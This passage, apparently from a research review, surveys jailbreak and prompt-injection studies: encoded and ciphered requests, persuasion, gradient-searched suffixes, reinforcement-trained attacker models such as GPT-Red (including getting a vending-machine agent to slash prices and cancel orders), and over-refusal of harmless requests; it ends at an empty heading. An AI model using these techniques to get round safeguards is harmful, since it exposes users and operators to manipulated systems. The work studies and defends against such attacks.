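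This makes the 60% success rate for Llama 3.1 8B in the seven-model study harder to interpret. If the model can read neither Base64 nor ROT13, most of its harmful answers presumably came from milder disguises, such as separated letters or another language. The judge may also have rated some muddled answers as partly harmful. "Obfuscation" covers both easily readable text and text that must be decoded, so a single success rate does not show how well each kind worked.

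Another experiment on small models found almost no effect. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average success rate of 1.3% for Base64, ROT13 and removing all vowels, tested on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. ROT13 never worked, and Base64 worked on at most 1.5% of requests to any model. Vowel removal, the only one of the three that a person can read without decoding, averaged 3.5% and reached 9% on one model. The success rate on Gemma 2 9B was at most 1% in this experiment, compared with 56% in the seven-model study.

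The two experiments used different requests, disguises and scoring, so both figures could be correct. The lower figure is probably a better estimate of the danger standard encodings pose to models of this size. It also fits better with the finding that these models often can't decode such text.

### Removing the parameters behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens inside a model after its refusal training fails. They looked for parameters that help the model write harmful answers, and tested whether removing those parameters would protect it against jailbreaks in general.

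They took plain harmful requests, together with harmful answers from a version of each model that no longer refused. For each parameter *w* they calculated a score *I*:

$$L = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request}), \qquad I(w) = w \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

*L* is low when the model assigns the harmful answer a high probability. The second factor in *I* is the slope, which measures how *L* responds to a small change in *w*. Setting *w* to zero changes *L* by roughly −*I*. If *w* is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so removing this parameter would raise *L* by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers pruned the parameters with the most negative scores, meaning they set them to zero, but kept those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. They pruned about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or roughly 70,000 to 140,000 in a model with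 14 billion.

They then sent 150 harmful requests in Base64 to the two models that could read it. An automated grader scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or a harmless reply, to 1, for a harmful reply that was specific and useful.

| Model | Average before | Average after | Answers above 0.3 before | Answers above 0.3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.139 | 0.016 | 20.9% | 2.0% |
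| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.112 | 0.027 | 17.8% | 3.1% |

Base64 was not a strong attack on these models even before pruning, and a minority of answers accounted for most of the harm. Pruning removed most of those answers, even though the researchers had used plain-language requests to choose which parameters to prune. Refusal training relies on the model recognising a harmful request in whatever form it arrives. Pruning makes the harmful answer itself harder for the model to write, so the form of the request should matter less.

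The pruned model may have scored lower because it had become worse at reading Base64, and Orgad and colleagues report no test with harmless Base64 questions that would rule this out. This is probably not the main explanation, because pruning also sharply reduced harmful answers to several attacks that used no encoding.

The pruned models kept most of their general abilities, but they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions, including some about personal finance. Training them on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so someone who had downloaded a pruned model could undo much of the protection. The paper presents this work as insight into how models are organised rather than a defence that is ready for use.

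### Disguise compared with plain wording

Ordinary persuasion is a fairly strong baseline for judging disguised text. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a University of Pennsylvania project, tested seven principles from the psychology of persuasion, including authority, flattery and appeals to shared identity. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering. Each conversation included a request for help making one of six regulated substances.

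For every principle the team wrote a pair of prompts, one that used it and a control of similar length, tone and context that didn't. They ran each combination 500 times:

$$3 \text{ models} \times 6 \text{ substances} \times 7 \text{ principles} \times 2 \text{ prompts} \times 500 = 126{,}000$$

Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with persuasion. It rose for every principle on every model, and 19 of these 21 increases were statistically significant. The largest increase, from 47% to 83%, came from first getting the model to agree to a smaller request. Flattery raised compliance only from 19% to 26%, and the model's reasoning sometimes described the user as trying to "butter me up". The researchers warn against ranking the principles, because the results depended heavily on how they worded each one.

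Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped, since the effect of persuasion is hard to measure on a request that always fails or always succeeds. The 35.3% therefore does not show how often these models usually comply with harmful requests. The increase of 16 percentage points is more informative, because the matched controls make persuasion the likely cause. The seven-model study found a much larger gap, about 55 points, between obfuscated and direct requests, but it had no such controls.

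Persuasion also did better in the Rome exercise, where students attacked a small Italian model. Giarrusso and colleagues found that encoding and obfuscation succeeded in 13 of 139 conversations (9.4%), the lowest rate of their seven families. Persuasion succeeded in 14.4% of conversations, and asking without any technique in 6.4%. The difference between encoding and no technique is small enough to be chance. This was not a controlled comparison, because the students chose their own techniques and many conversations combined several. Still, the results give little reason to think that disguised text was an especially good choice for someone with two hours to attack a small model.

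### Newer and larger models

For models of intermediate capability, how thoroughly a request is disguised seems to matter more than how the disguise looks. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) compared harmful requests superficially disguised in mathematical notation with others that a second model had rewritten more thoroughly. On one standard set of requests, the superficial disguises succeeded 11.0% of the time and plain requests 10.0%. The two averages cover different models, and on the four that received both, plain requests succeeded 8.0% of the time. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the superficial disguises did worse than plain requests, perhaps because they made the prompts look suspicious.

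The deeper rewriting averaged 46.3%. GPT-5 resisted it better than most older models, answering between 13% and 32% of the requests depending on the version, compared with 50% to 60% for GPT-4o mini. But Gemini 3 Flash, also a fairly new model, answered between 59% and 67%, so newer models are not always more resistant.

The largest test on frontier models is Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco sent 7,826 harmful requests to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, each in six fixed disguises or templates, for a total of 46,956 attempts per model. An answer counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, from different companies, rated it harmful. Opus 4.8 produced 80 such answers (0.17%) and Fable 5 produced 17 (0.04%). The six included role-play and other templates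 as well as Base64 and ciphers, so the encodings account for no more than these totals.

Persuasion worked more often, on 3.00% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.42% to Fable 5. These rates count one attempt per request, whereas the fixed disguises had six, so a direct comparison understates how often the disguises worked. But persuasion would still have the higher success rate even if every success with the disguises involved a different request. The 80 successes on Opus 4.8 would then represent 1.0% of requests, and the figure for Fable 5 would be 0.2%. Persuasion worked on 7.63% of requests to the newer Fable 5.1, which Franco did not test with the fixed disguises.

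The contrast with the 62.3% on small models is partly due to scoring, because Franco's judges had to agree that an answer was really harmful. The 7.1% that the seven-model study rated fully harmful is a better comparison, and it is still about forty times the rate for Opus 4.8. A small model may fail to answer a Base64 request because it can't read it, but GPT-4 could already read Base64 in 2023, so this is very unlikely to be what protects models several generations newer. Either their refusal training now covers these disguises or a safeguard classifier catches them. Franco could see only the final responses and so couldn't tell which was responsible.

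### Disguises that are not on the list

All of these experiments used disguises that the researchers had chosen in advance. Developers can add the same disguises to refusal training or build decoders for them. A low success rate may therefore mean that a model recognises harmful requests in any form it can read, or only that its developer had prepared for those disguises. Testing more requests doesn't show which explanation is right. Franco's 46,956 attempts per model test six disguises and templates thoroughly, but provide very little evidence about how the models would respond to others.

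The lists also leave out much of what experienced attackers do. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) is mainly about the quality of jailbroken answers, but it also catalogues attacks that combine an encoding with other techniques. Some of these attacks come from a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people to report weaknesses.

Even a good list of disguises goes out of date. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues found that alphabets they had invented did not work, even after they showed the model more than ten examples, so anyone listing disguises then would have had good reason to leave invented alphabets out. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) found that some newer frontier models could follow invented ciphers and gave harmful answers in them, while older and smaller models produced mostly gibberish.

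## Experiments with prompts written by machines

Programs that write adversarial prompts differ mainly in the feedback they use. Some use the target model's internal gradients, some use only its replies, and some train an attacker model on rewards over many rounds. The type of feedback largely determines who can run a program and what its prompts look like.

### The methods of 2023

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used a method called GCG, which adds a string to the end of a request and uses gradients to search for a version that makes the target likely to open its answer with agreement. The gradients are slopes, like those in the pruning experiment, that indicate which changes to the string are worth trying. Calculating them requires a copy of the model, so the researchers searched on small open models and then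 tried the strings on commercial ones. They got harmful answers to 99 of 100 requests on Vicuna, one of the open models. The strings also worked on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but on only 2.1% of requests to Claude.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, a method that uses an attacker model and a judge model and needs only the target model's replies. PAIR often succeeded within 20 queries, whereas GCG needed about 256,000. It worked on 88% of requests to Vicuna and 48% of those to GPT-4, but on no more than 4% of those to Llama 2 or either of two Claude models.

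Two other systems from the same year, TAP and AutoDAN, also worked without gradients. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) explains that TAP has a language model revise a prompt repeatedly, while AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, which makes many variants of a prompt, keeps the best and recombines them. TAP follows several lines of revision at once, like the branches of a tree.

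Strings that work on one model may fail on another. In tests by Chao and colleagues, GCG strings found on Vicuna worked on only 4% of requests to GPT-4, far below the earlier figure. The two teams used different versions of GPT-4 and judged success differently, so it's hard to say how much of the difference is real.

### Why some of these prompts are unreadable

GCG's search doesn't select for grammar or meaning, and only a tiny share of all possible token strings are sentences, so the search nearly always ends with gibberish. PAIR's prompts read naturally, whatever their purpose, because its attacker is a language model, which has learned to write probable text.

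Researchers measure this difference as perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p_k\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability that a language model gives to token *k* after reading the ones before it. The perplexity is 20 if every token has a probability of 1 in 20, and 5,000 if every token has a probability of 1 in 5,000. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) point out in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* that a filter that blocks text with high perplexity can easily catch gibberish. Such a filter would not normally block a fluent paragraph, because its perplexity is low.

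*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on two commercial models from 2024. The paper's own method uses an attacker model to write thousands of prompts at once, tests them on a smaller stand-in for the target, and keeps the best.

| Method | Low perplexity? | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | No | 12.5% | 3.0% |
| PAIR | Yes | 39.0% | 3.0% |
| CipherChat, the 2023 cipher method | No | 10.0% | 6.5% |
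| Bijection, which uses invented ciphers | No | 72.3% | 91.2% |
| Jailbreak-Zero | Yes | 99.5% | 96.0% |

The methods differ in how many prompts they try, so the table is a poor guide to how well a typical prompt works. It does show that a machine-written attack can succeed without looking strange. Hu and colleagues also found that an attacker that concentrates only on what works best tends to repeat a few strategies or write prompts that no real user would send, and both make its output less useful for testing.

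### Attackers trained on rewards

PAIR's attacker learns within a conversation, but its parameters never change, so it starts over with each new request. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning keeps what it learns from one request to the next, because the training updates its parameters.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft project, trained small open models this way. For each harmful goal the attacker makes a group of attempts, and a judge model gives each one a reward *r* between 0 and 1. Training then compares every attempt with the rest of its group:

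$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Suppose four attempts earn 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8. The average is 0.25 and σ is about 0.33, so their values of *A* are roughly −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 1.7. Training makes prompts like the fourth more likely and prompts like the others less likely. If all four earn the same reward, the attacker learns nothing from them.

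A trained attacker with 7 billion parameters succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 84.5% of requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, using conversations of up to five turns. Before training, it succeeded on 37%. A trained attacker with 14 billion parameters reached 91%. The larger attacker also succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests to three models it had not encountered in training, though all three were small.

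Removing an attacker model's refusals achieved much less. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried several models whose safety training other people had undone. These succeeded on 11% to 55% of requests, so a model that doesn't refuse to write attacks must still learn to write effective ones.

The researchers then alternated between training an attacker and training a defender. The defender, a 7-billion-parameter model, earned rewards for safe answers to attacks and for helpful answers to harmless requests. The researchers gave the attacker a head start because, when both models began untrained, the defender quickly blocked almost everything. The rewards then hardly varied, so neither model had much to learn from.

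| Test of the defender | Before | Trained against 7B attacker | Trained against 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks that succeed | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| "Do Anything Now" attacks that succeed | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |

Training against the stronger attacker produced the more robust defender. Some of that robustness may be caution, since the defender also refused about one in nine harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The "Do Anything Now" prompts, a family of role-play jailbreaks, remained a problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their attacker had settled on a narrow set of framings, so the defender was trained against little else. They tried two published remedies for this narrowing, and neither solved it.

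Other 2026 projects change what the attacker learns from. Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted to train an attacker that could pursue goals it had not seen in training. A larger model wrote examples and a scoring guide for each training goal, and the team then tested the attacker on new goals with separate detectors. The attacker, an 8-billion-parameter model that had been through ordinary safety training, did better on both old and new goals than it had before attack training. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge along with the attacker and defender, on the grounds that a fixed judge can steer the attacker away from the target's real weaknesses.

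### GPT-Red

The largest project of this kind is GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming system that OpenAI announced in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. They call it the largest documented safety training run.

GPT-Red mainly studies prompt injection. It covers text planted in emails, web pages and files, as well as direct injection, in which a chat message tries to override the developer's instructions. The project treated jailbreaks that target refusals as secondary and trained less on them.

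In each round, the system picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and a place where the attacker may put text. GPT-Red, the attacker, can try out drafts on the defender and see how it reacts before submitting a final version. The defender then resumes its task with the attack in place, and both models learn from the outcome. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender has to resist the attack and finish the original task, so it can't succeed by doing nothing.

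GPT-Red earns zero reward for an invalid attack. Programs and language models check that it has changed only what a realistic attacker could change, such as a single search result, and that it has followed any limits on length or format. Without these checks, it could earn rewards by tampering with parts of the test that no outsider could reach.

For refusal jailbreaks, a scoring guide measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful one possible. GPT-Red is trained to raise this score, and the defender is trained to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer. The system rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden material and ask for it in another form, such as a translation, because the answer would tell the user nothing new. It also rejects prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation. The second rule presumably excludes gibberish of the kind GCG finds,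 and perhaps many encoded prompts, so this part of the training may do little to protect the defender against them.

### Why one defender was not enough

When Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as Microsoft's did. An attacker gains nothing by trying other strategies while one keeps winning. They therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including some highly resistant to particular types of attack, so that it had to find each one's weaknesses.

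In one experiment, an attacker was trained against nine fixed defenders, and the attacks it found for each defender were then replayed on the other eight. Many did not work on the other defenders, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to individual models. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose a varied pool of defenders as a possible next step for their own method but have not tested it.

Training the defenders at the same time as the attackers also mattered. Attackers that trained against fixed defenders became good at beating those models but did worse on new ones. In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders became more robust, and improved faster, when they trained against an improving attacker than when they trained against one with fixed parameters.

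### Comparison with human red-teamers

Wallace and colleagues rebuilt the scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which people tried to plant instructions in material that an AI agent would read. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement accompanying the paper.

Part of this gap comes from being able to test attacks on the target. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's extra training, roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did much better when it could test drafts. GPT-Red did better still. The contest also fixed the scenarios in advance, and the paper acknowledges that people may find scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would never try.

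GPT-Red has had some success outside such contests. OpenAI set it against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an expensive item to 50 cents, to order another and offer it at the same price, and to cancel a customer's order. In a separate test with ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red continued to make progress on the harder ones.

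Weaker evidence points in the same direction. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared an evolutionary search with manual testing by experts on one open model with 20 billion parameters. With the same number of queries, the search found 47 weaknesses and the experts found 12. The researchers used their own detectors, which were 89% accurate, and their categories of weakness went well beyond jailbreaks.

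### Results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. For the hardest tests, the researchers trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and held out the stronger half. They also held out some datasets and the whole area of agentic coding.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
| The rebuilt competition | GPT-Red, with practice on the target | Under 4% succeeded |
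| Hardest held-out sets | Mainly GPT-Red | Defender resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |
| Original competition attacks | People | Defender resisted all, after correction of one grading error |

The results differ so much mainly because the tests differ. The 0.05% figure is an average over every attempt, including weak ones, whereas the hardest sets include attacks that the researchers chose because they had often worked. Scoring errors also prevent results on some of these sets from reaching 100%.

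Earlier models did far worse on some of the same tests. On one class of direct injection, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from GPT-Red. The controlled experiment with improving and fixed attackers is better evidence that the method works, though on a smaller scale. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests.

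### What the developer's own tests leave open

OpenAI built GPT-Red, used it to train GPT-5.6, and then used it again as the main test of GPT-5.6's resistance to prompt injection. A low success rate for GPT-Red may mean that GPT-5.6 resists injections in general, or only that it has learned to recognise the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to write. The held-out sets reduce this worry because they contain unfamiliar tasks, but GPT-Red still generated most of their attacks.

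The human attacks are independent of GPT-Red, but the attackers wrote them for earlier models and couldn't revise them when GPT-5.6 resisted. A harder test would use attackers who adapt to the finished model, such as people with plenty of time or a new attacker model trained from a different starting point. OpenAI sensibly keeps GPT-Red internal for safety reasons, but this means outsiders can't repeat its tests. However, the rebuilt competition exaggerates the danger in one respect, because it left out the deployed model's other safeguards.

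All of these robustness figures concern prompt injection. A model that ignores instructions in a stranger's email may still answer a harmful question from its own user, because resisting prompt injection depends on recognising who is giving the instruction, while refusing a harmful question depends on recognising harm. On jailbreaks, OpenAI says that it searched automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 for the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, an older AI chip. This shows how seriously the company took the problem, but it doesn't measure how many jailbreaks remain.

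### The relative ability of attacker and target

GPT-Red began as one of the most capable models available, and most attackers have only weaker models. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested how much the attacking model's capability matters, using more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They first removed the attacker models' refusals. They then tested each pair on 50 harmful requests with up to four methods, including PAIR and TAP, and counted a request as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

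The researchers measured ability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They converted these shares, *a* for the attacker and *t* for the target, into a gap:

$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The success rate then follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(k\delta + b)}}$$

The median fitted curve has *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. If attacker and target have the same score, the formula gives a success rate of about 31%. An attacker that scores 73% would succeed about 72% of the time against a target that scores 50%. If the scores were reversed, the rate would fall to about 7.5%.

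More capable models were better attackers and harder targets. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in subjects such as psychology than in science and mathematics, perhaps because these methods work mostly by persuasion. But strong models do well in nearly every subject, so the correlation is only weak evidence for that explanation.

Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. No people took part in the experiment. The forecast uses an assumed test score of 89.8% to represent a human attacker, and it depends on people attacking much as these four methods do. It may well be right about people who only talk to a model, but we can learn little from it about people who use software to search for jailbreaks.

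Four early Llama models resisted jailbreaks far better than their scores predicted. The researchers attribute this to heavy safety training, which also made the Llama 2 models refuse harmless requests. A model's resistance therefore depends only partly on its ability, and developers can influence the other factors.

The paper also warns that the curve may not hold for models trained specifically to attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't. Training more than doubled the success of their 7-billion-parameter attacker against GPT-4.1, though it presumably added little to the attacker's general knowledge. So a developer can't assume that a model is safe from every attacker that scores lower on an exam.

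### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether a model needs special training to attack well. They gave four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, written instructions to jailbreak nine other models, and no further help. Each conversation could last up to ten turns. The test used 70 harmful requests, and judge models scored the answers for harm.

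For 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score. This overall success rate of 97.14% applies to someone who can try every attacker on every target. As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of requests. Qwen3 235B succeeded on 12.86%, partly because it kept revealing its plans to the model it was supposed to persuade. As a target, DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one attacker a maximally harmful answer on 90% of requests, compared with 61.43% for GPT-4o and 2.86%, or two requests, for Claude 4 Sonnet.

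In a control experiment, the researchers sent the requests directly, and even the weakest target gave a maximally harmful answer only about 4% of the time, so the conversations clearly made a difference. In a second control, they gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, and 4 of 900 replies (0.4%) reached the highest score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential. The difference is smaller than 97.14% against 0.4%, however, because the first figure counts requests and the second counts single replies. In the main experiment, between 2.3% and 7.9% of single replies reached the top score, depending on the subject. That is still much higher than 0.4%, but the control tested only one non-reasoning model, and Qwen3's results show that reasoning alone doesn't make a good attacker.

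The researchers reduced harmful replies by adding a fixed reminder to every message, telling the target to refuse if earlier messages had been leading towards harm. With the reminder in place and DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only 5 of 900 prompts produced a maximally harmful reply. The test covered ten requests and did not measure how often the reminder would disrupt harmless conversations.

### Who gains from automation

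Hagendorff and colleagues argue that jailbreaking has become cheap and open to non-experts, since one set of instructions and an ordinary reasoning model can replace a skilled team. Their experiment supports this only partly, because writing the instructions still took expertise. The researchers refined them through extensive testing, and the attacking models mostly used persuasive strategies that the instructions suggested. But instructions are easy to copy, so one expert's work can serve many people who couldn't have done it themselves.

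No single developer controls the supply of capable attackers. Panfilov and colleagues point out that each strong new open-weight model raises the risk for systems already in use, and they recommend retesting those systems whenever such a model appears.

Developers also benefit from this automation because it produces more training examples than people can write. They have better feedback than most attackers, too. GPT-Red often had access to the probabilities the defending model assigned to its words and to scores from judge models, while an outsider attacking a commercial service usually sees only the reply. This advantage largely disappears for open-weight models, which attackers can study and query without limit.

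Defenders also have to keep training on an attacker's output after the first success. Hu and colleagues found that their method still worked on a model after safety training against the weaknesses the method had exposed in an earlier round. Panfilov and colleagues cite a conclusion by Howe and colleagues that extra computation helps attackers more than it helps defenders who train against them. OpenAI is more hopeful and expects each more robust model to produce a better attacker, which will make the next model more robust. Its results from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 fit that expectation for prompt injection, at least when GPT-Red is the attacker.

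## What a reported success rate measures

The success rates in the last two sections range from 0.04% to almost 100%, partly because models differ a great deal, but also because studies count successes differently and the judges that decide what counts as a success are often wrong. Most studies also send only harmful requests, so their results don't show whether a model refused because it recognised the harm or because it refuses anything odd. Even when a model answers a harmful request, the answer may be poor.

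### Graders that reward any answer

An early paper reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and printed the start of an answer about making a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). GPT-4's full answers were mostly vague or incoherent and contained nothing usable about explosives.

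They blamed graders that count an answer as a success whenever it doesn't explicitly refuse. Their replacement, StrongREJECT, has a language model score each answer with this formula:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is scored 0 or 1, while "specific" and "convincing" are ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1. If a model agrees enthusiastically and then rambles, it might get 0 for being specific and 0.25 for being convincing. Its score would be the average of those two ratings, 0.125, whereas a program that searches for refusal phrases would give it a 1.

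Souly and colleagues compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On the same scale, the search for refusal phrases overestimated harm by 0.48 on average, and four graders based on language models overestimated it by between 0.15 and 0.35. StrongREJECT was within about 0.02 of the human ratings on average. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the jailbreaks that the phrase search ranked highest tended to be ones that people ranked low.

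### The same answers, scored four ways

Better graders exist now, but researchers still choose among very different ones. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four automated judges on the same 596 answers, each already labelled by three people. One judge was HarmBench's purpose-built classifier, and the others were small general models instructed to grade answers.

A judge's precision is the share of the answers it labels harmful that are harmful. Its recall is the share of all harmful answers that it labels harmful. The last column below follows from these two figures and the number of answers that people labeled harmful, about 270.

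| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

A paper could therefore report 3% or 53% for the same attack on the same model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the general models, because Gao didn't tune the models' instructions and used data that HarmBench's makers had collected to validate their own classifier. Larger models with better instructions would probably do better.

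Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. That works for the HarmBench classifier, whose 53% becomes 44%, but it doesn't help a judge that misses most of the harm. The full correction is

$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, this converts 8.4% back to about 45%. It requires people to label a sample of the same answers, since a judge's precision and recall may differ from one set of answers to another.

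Chouldechova and colleagues show how this can distort a comparison between models. In their example, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first model, the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks clearly safer even though the two are equally safe. In practice, another team noticed that two of its judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's harmless ways of responding as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models.

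### Many attempts, many false alarms

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) give the most pessimistic assessment of judges. They collected 6,642 human labels for answers that four open models gave under five kinds of attack, then tested four published judges on a balanced subset. On average, the judges did little better than chance. Combining them didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

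These were unusually hard cases, however. To save money, people labelled only answers that StrongREJECT's smaller, downloadable grader had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. "Near chance" therefore describes judges' accuracy on flagged answers, not on all answers, though flagged answers are the ones a success rate counts.

This matters most for attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N resends a request up to 10,000 times with random changes to its characters and counts a success if the judge flags any of the answers. Suppose that the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm is

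$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

and over 10,000 it is nearly certain. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks and, after they corrected for the judge's precision, the lowest.

Even with a perfect judge, the reported success rate rises with the number of attempts allowed per request. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG, the gradient-based search from 2023. The new method had 392 attempts at each request, while GCG had one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a Llama 2 model without a jailbreak, 50 times each, and got at least one "success" on 83% of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks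 had reached 88% on that model, though with a slightly different judge.

Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one clearly did.

### The missing harmless requests

Most of these errors make attacks look stronger than they are, but studies of encoded prompts have a problem that makes models look safer.

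A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests written in look-alike characters may decode the text and detect the harm, or it may refuse everything written that way. Finding out which requires testing it on harmless requests written in the same characters. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, from September 2026, surveyed eleven papers on encoded and similar attacks and found only one that reported how often models refused harmless requests after the same transformation.

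The study ran this test on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and measured a harm gap:

$$\text{harm gap} = \text{refusal rate on harmful requests} - \text{refusal rate on harmless requests}$$

The gap between a model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests is 1 if it refuses all the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones. It is 0 if the model refuses both equally often, for example by refusing everything or nothing.

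| Model | Harmful refused, plain | Harmful refused, look-alikes | Harmless refused, plain | Harmless refused, look-alikes | Gap, plain | Gap, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 99% | 10% | 99% | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 91% | 11% | 30% | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 93% | 16% | 48% | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 91% | 1% | 63% | 0.37 | 0.28 |

In plain text, Llama refused 92 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones, a gap of 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82. In look-alike characters, it refused 99 of each, so the gap was 0. A test that used only harmful requests would have ranked Llama as the safest of the four models, even though it refused harmless requests just as often. The same test would have ranked Qwen last, tied with Mistral, even though Qwen was the best at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

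All four models could usually restate the text when asked, so they hadn't simply failed to read it. All but Tülu did this about equally well for harmful and harmless requests. But the judge also counted answers as refusals if they were irrelevant or merely repeated the request. Two other language models checked a sample of its verdicts and put 63% and 49% of its refusals in that category, so some of the apparent caution may be confusion.

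A model that reacts to a request's format may behave quite differently in another format. Llama's 99% refusal rate with look-alike characters would have been a very poor guide to how it handled the bold letters that Unicode, the standard list of computer characters, provides for mathematics. With those letters, it refused only 59% of the harmful requests, along with 41% of the harmless ones. One could argue that a model should refuse look-alike text anyway, since few honest users send it, but the researchers take no position on that.

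### Separating the template from the characters

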